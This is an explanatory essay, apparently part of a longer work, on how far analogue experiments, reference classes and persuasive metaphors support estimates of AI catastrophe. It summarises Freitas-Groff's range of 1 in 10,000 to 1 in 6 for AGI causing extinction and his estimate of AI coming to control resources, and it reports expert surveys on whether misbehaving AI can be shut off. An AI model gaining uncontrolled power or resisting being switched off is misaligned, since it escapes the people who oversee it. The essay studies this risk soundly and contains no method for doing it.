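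In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting this effect in a very cold gas. He told a newspaper that such work could provide "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction", while another physicist, Daniel Harlow, said it would teach us nothing about black holes.

*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* supports a qualified version of Steinhauer's view. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) accept that matching equations are not enough, since two unrelated things can obey similar equations. The evidence carries over only if the theories of the gas and the black hole share an uncertain assumption. Here that assumption concerns extremely short waves. Hawking traced the radiation back to waves so short that his theory probably does not apply to them, and the theory of dumb holes has the same weakness. Some theoretical work suggests that these waves make little difference to the result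 in either case. If so, seeing the effect in the gas makes the shared assumption more probable, and therefore Hawking's account of black holes more probable too.

With X for the shared assumption, T for the claim about the target and E for the laboratory result, we can write their conclusion like this:

P(T | E) − P(T) = [P(X | E) − P(X)] × [P(T | X) − P(T | not X)]

The first bracket is how much the experiment changes the probability of the shared assumption, and the second is how much that assumption matters to the target. If either is zero, the experiment is no evidence about black holes. The table of ten analogies uses the same formula. The first analogy raised the probability of X from 50% to 80%, a change of 0.3, and multiplying that by 0.08 gives the rise of 2.4 percentage points.

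Dardashti and colleagues also prove that repeating the experiment in more materials has a limited effect. In one of their examples, anyone who starts out thinking the shared assumption more likely than not learns nearly everything she can from the first three or four successes. They also find that we learn more from a source we understand less well. That makes sense, because we learn little from a result we already expected. It is another reason why familiar facts about chimpanzees should change few people's minds.

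Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this argument begs the question. The experiments can show that anything Hawking's model describes would radiate. But physicists want to know whether the model describes real black holes, and they can't learn that from an experiment on a gas. Anyone who supposes that the assumption probably holds for both black holes and the gas has already taken for granted part of what she set out to show. If the argument worked, the three argue, more laboratory work could make us ever more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole".

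They illustrate this with consciousness. A functionalist, who thinks that anything organised in the right way is conscious, and a dualist, who thinks that minds are something beyond the physical world, wonder whether China's population as a whole could be conscious. The two observe thousands of individual humans, all conscious. The dualist will rightly complain that this teaches her nothing about China's population. The example may be less damaging than it looks, because a dualist also expects individual humans to be conscious. The observations are equally probable on both views, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and Dardashti and colleagues would agree that she has learned nothing.

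The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Dardashti and colleagues say that even a huge range of experiments would not settle whether black holes radiate. Crowther and colleagues accept that the mathematics gives a small increase in probability once we grant the link, and they think the experiments are useful for exploring the model. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) takes a middle position, that such experiments have limited but real value as evidence. The dispute is over whether we have a reason, independent of the analogue, to think that the same assumption holds for the target.

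Scientists often have good grounds for thinking that a system they can test behaves like one they can't. To learn how well iron conducts heat in the Earth's core, researchers squeezed and heated samples in the laboratory to the pressure and temperature of the core, and they had good grounds for thinking that iron behaves the same way there. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) distinguishes an experiment's internal validity, which means that it supports conclusions about the system tested, from its external validity, which means that it also supports conclusions about the systems we care about. Tests of present language models may be internally valid. Whether their results apply to a superintelligence depends on whether training shapes the motives of much more capable systems in the same way, and the tests can't establish this on their own.

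### Counting cases instead of choosing one

A reference class is a set of past cases that we use to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case, based on how often it occurred in the set. An insurer, for example, estimates a forty-year-old's risk of dying from the death rate among past forty-year-olds. Counting all the cases leaves much less room for picking a convenient example.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. He collected several classes that the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong to and worked out how often something like extinction had happened in each. The table gives his figures for a fifty-year period.

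| Class | What he counted | Lowest and highest estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Extinctions so far (none) | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
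| AI systems to date | Serious incidents, extended to eight billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |

The probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. The upper figure is about 1,700 times the lower one.

Much of the spread in estimates comes from deciding which species belong in the class. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the only "much more capable species", the estimate is 50%. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has wiped out another species. Dividing that 50% by the eight great ape species gives about 6%, and dividing it by 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

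It is hard to say which of these is right. Someone who thinks only human-level intelligence matters will refuse to divide at all. On the other side, Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Leaving out the apes would hide the fact that greater intelligence does not always bring power. The estimate also depends on which species are counted as possible victims. Projections suggest that about 16% of all mammal species will die out within a century, far below the figure for large animals.

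The class of earlier inventions has a different weakness. None of them has caused extinction, so the estimate depends on how many we count and on the assumption we start with. With his starting assumption, *n* harmless inventions give an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1). Counting seven inventions that once seemed threatening gives about 6%, and counting eighty gives about 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. There is no agreed list of such inventions, so the result is partly subjective.

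Even the choice of average makes a large difference. The ordinary average of the fifty-year estimates across the classes is about 4%, while the geometric average, which gives very small estimates much more influence, is about 0.03%. For two estimates of 1% and 0.0001%, the ordinary average is about 0.5% and the geometric average is 0.01%. Freitas-Groff also gives the most weight to the class of capable species, which raises the result, and he admits that such weights are a matter of judgement.

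He also estimated the share of resources now available to people that AGI would come to control, at between 5% and 60%. For this estimate he could also use governments and companies as analogies, since they control a large share of wealth although no single person in them does. On his figures, people should expect AI to gain a good deal of control even if extinction is unlikely. But this need not be a catastrophe, since a trusted system might manage a great deal on people's behalf.

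### Whether any class fits AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no suitable reference class. A class is useful when the new case arises in much the same way as the old ones. Nothing like a superintelligence has ever existed, and the extinction of animals is little evidence of whether anyone will build one or lose control of it. A forecaster therefore has to choose a class by intuition.

Critics of such forecasts call the resulting argument "reference class tennis". One side cites the extinction of large animals, the other cites the safety record of earlier inventions, and they are back to trading analogies. Freitas-Groff thinks this objection is informative but not decisive. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low figure. In his exercise, people should worry more about AI the more they rely on what humans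 did to other animals. He adds that the best forecasters usually start from a past frequency and then adjust it, even when that frequency feels wrong for the case at hand.

That last reply is weaker than it looks, because psychologists studied forecasters on questions whose answers later became known, such as whether a project would finish on time. Those forecasters could learn which reference classes worked, but nobody can do that for extinction. His other reply is better, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of it, since they mainly object to basing policy on the numbers. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on safety, but it can still be used to correct someone who thinks history makes the danger certain or impossible.

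Reference classes and analogies differ only in degree. Even the insurer has to decide whether to compare her customer with all forty-year-olds or only with those who smoke. But she has records of thousands of deaths in either group and will soon find out if her prices are wrong. The fewer cases a class contains, and the easier it is to propose an equally reasonable alternative, the more it resembles an ordinary analogy.

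### Persuasion and support

An analogy's persuasiveness is a poor measure of its likelihood ratio. In a 2011 study, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report on crime in an invented city. One version called crime a beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city, but both gave the same crime figures. The beast version led more people to recommend tougher policing, and the virus version led more to recommend social reforms. Most people said the figures had influenced them. The writer could have used either word whatever the facts were, so the metaphor was no evidence about which policy would work.

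In 2014, Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the study in four experiments and found no effect of the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied the next year with new experiments that did show an effect. The effect may be small, or it may depend on which policies people can choose from. It would be rash to assume that calling AI a tiger cub or a rite of passage changes many minds.

AI experts may be harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and randomly assigned each to read one of four short texts. Three were Stuart Russell's summary of the dangers of AI, a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. The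 experts rated statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" before and after reading.

Worry rose slightly, but this could have been chance, and the vivid scenario had much the same effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people reached the second set of ratings, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing of the four, yet it did not clearly change what they believed, perhaps because they had already heard the argument and taken it into account.

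Field found larger differences between experts who knew the ideas of AI safety research and those who did not. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they do not know the research. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Teaching these ideas to a random half of a group of experts could separate the two explanations, though it would take much more than one short text.
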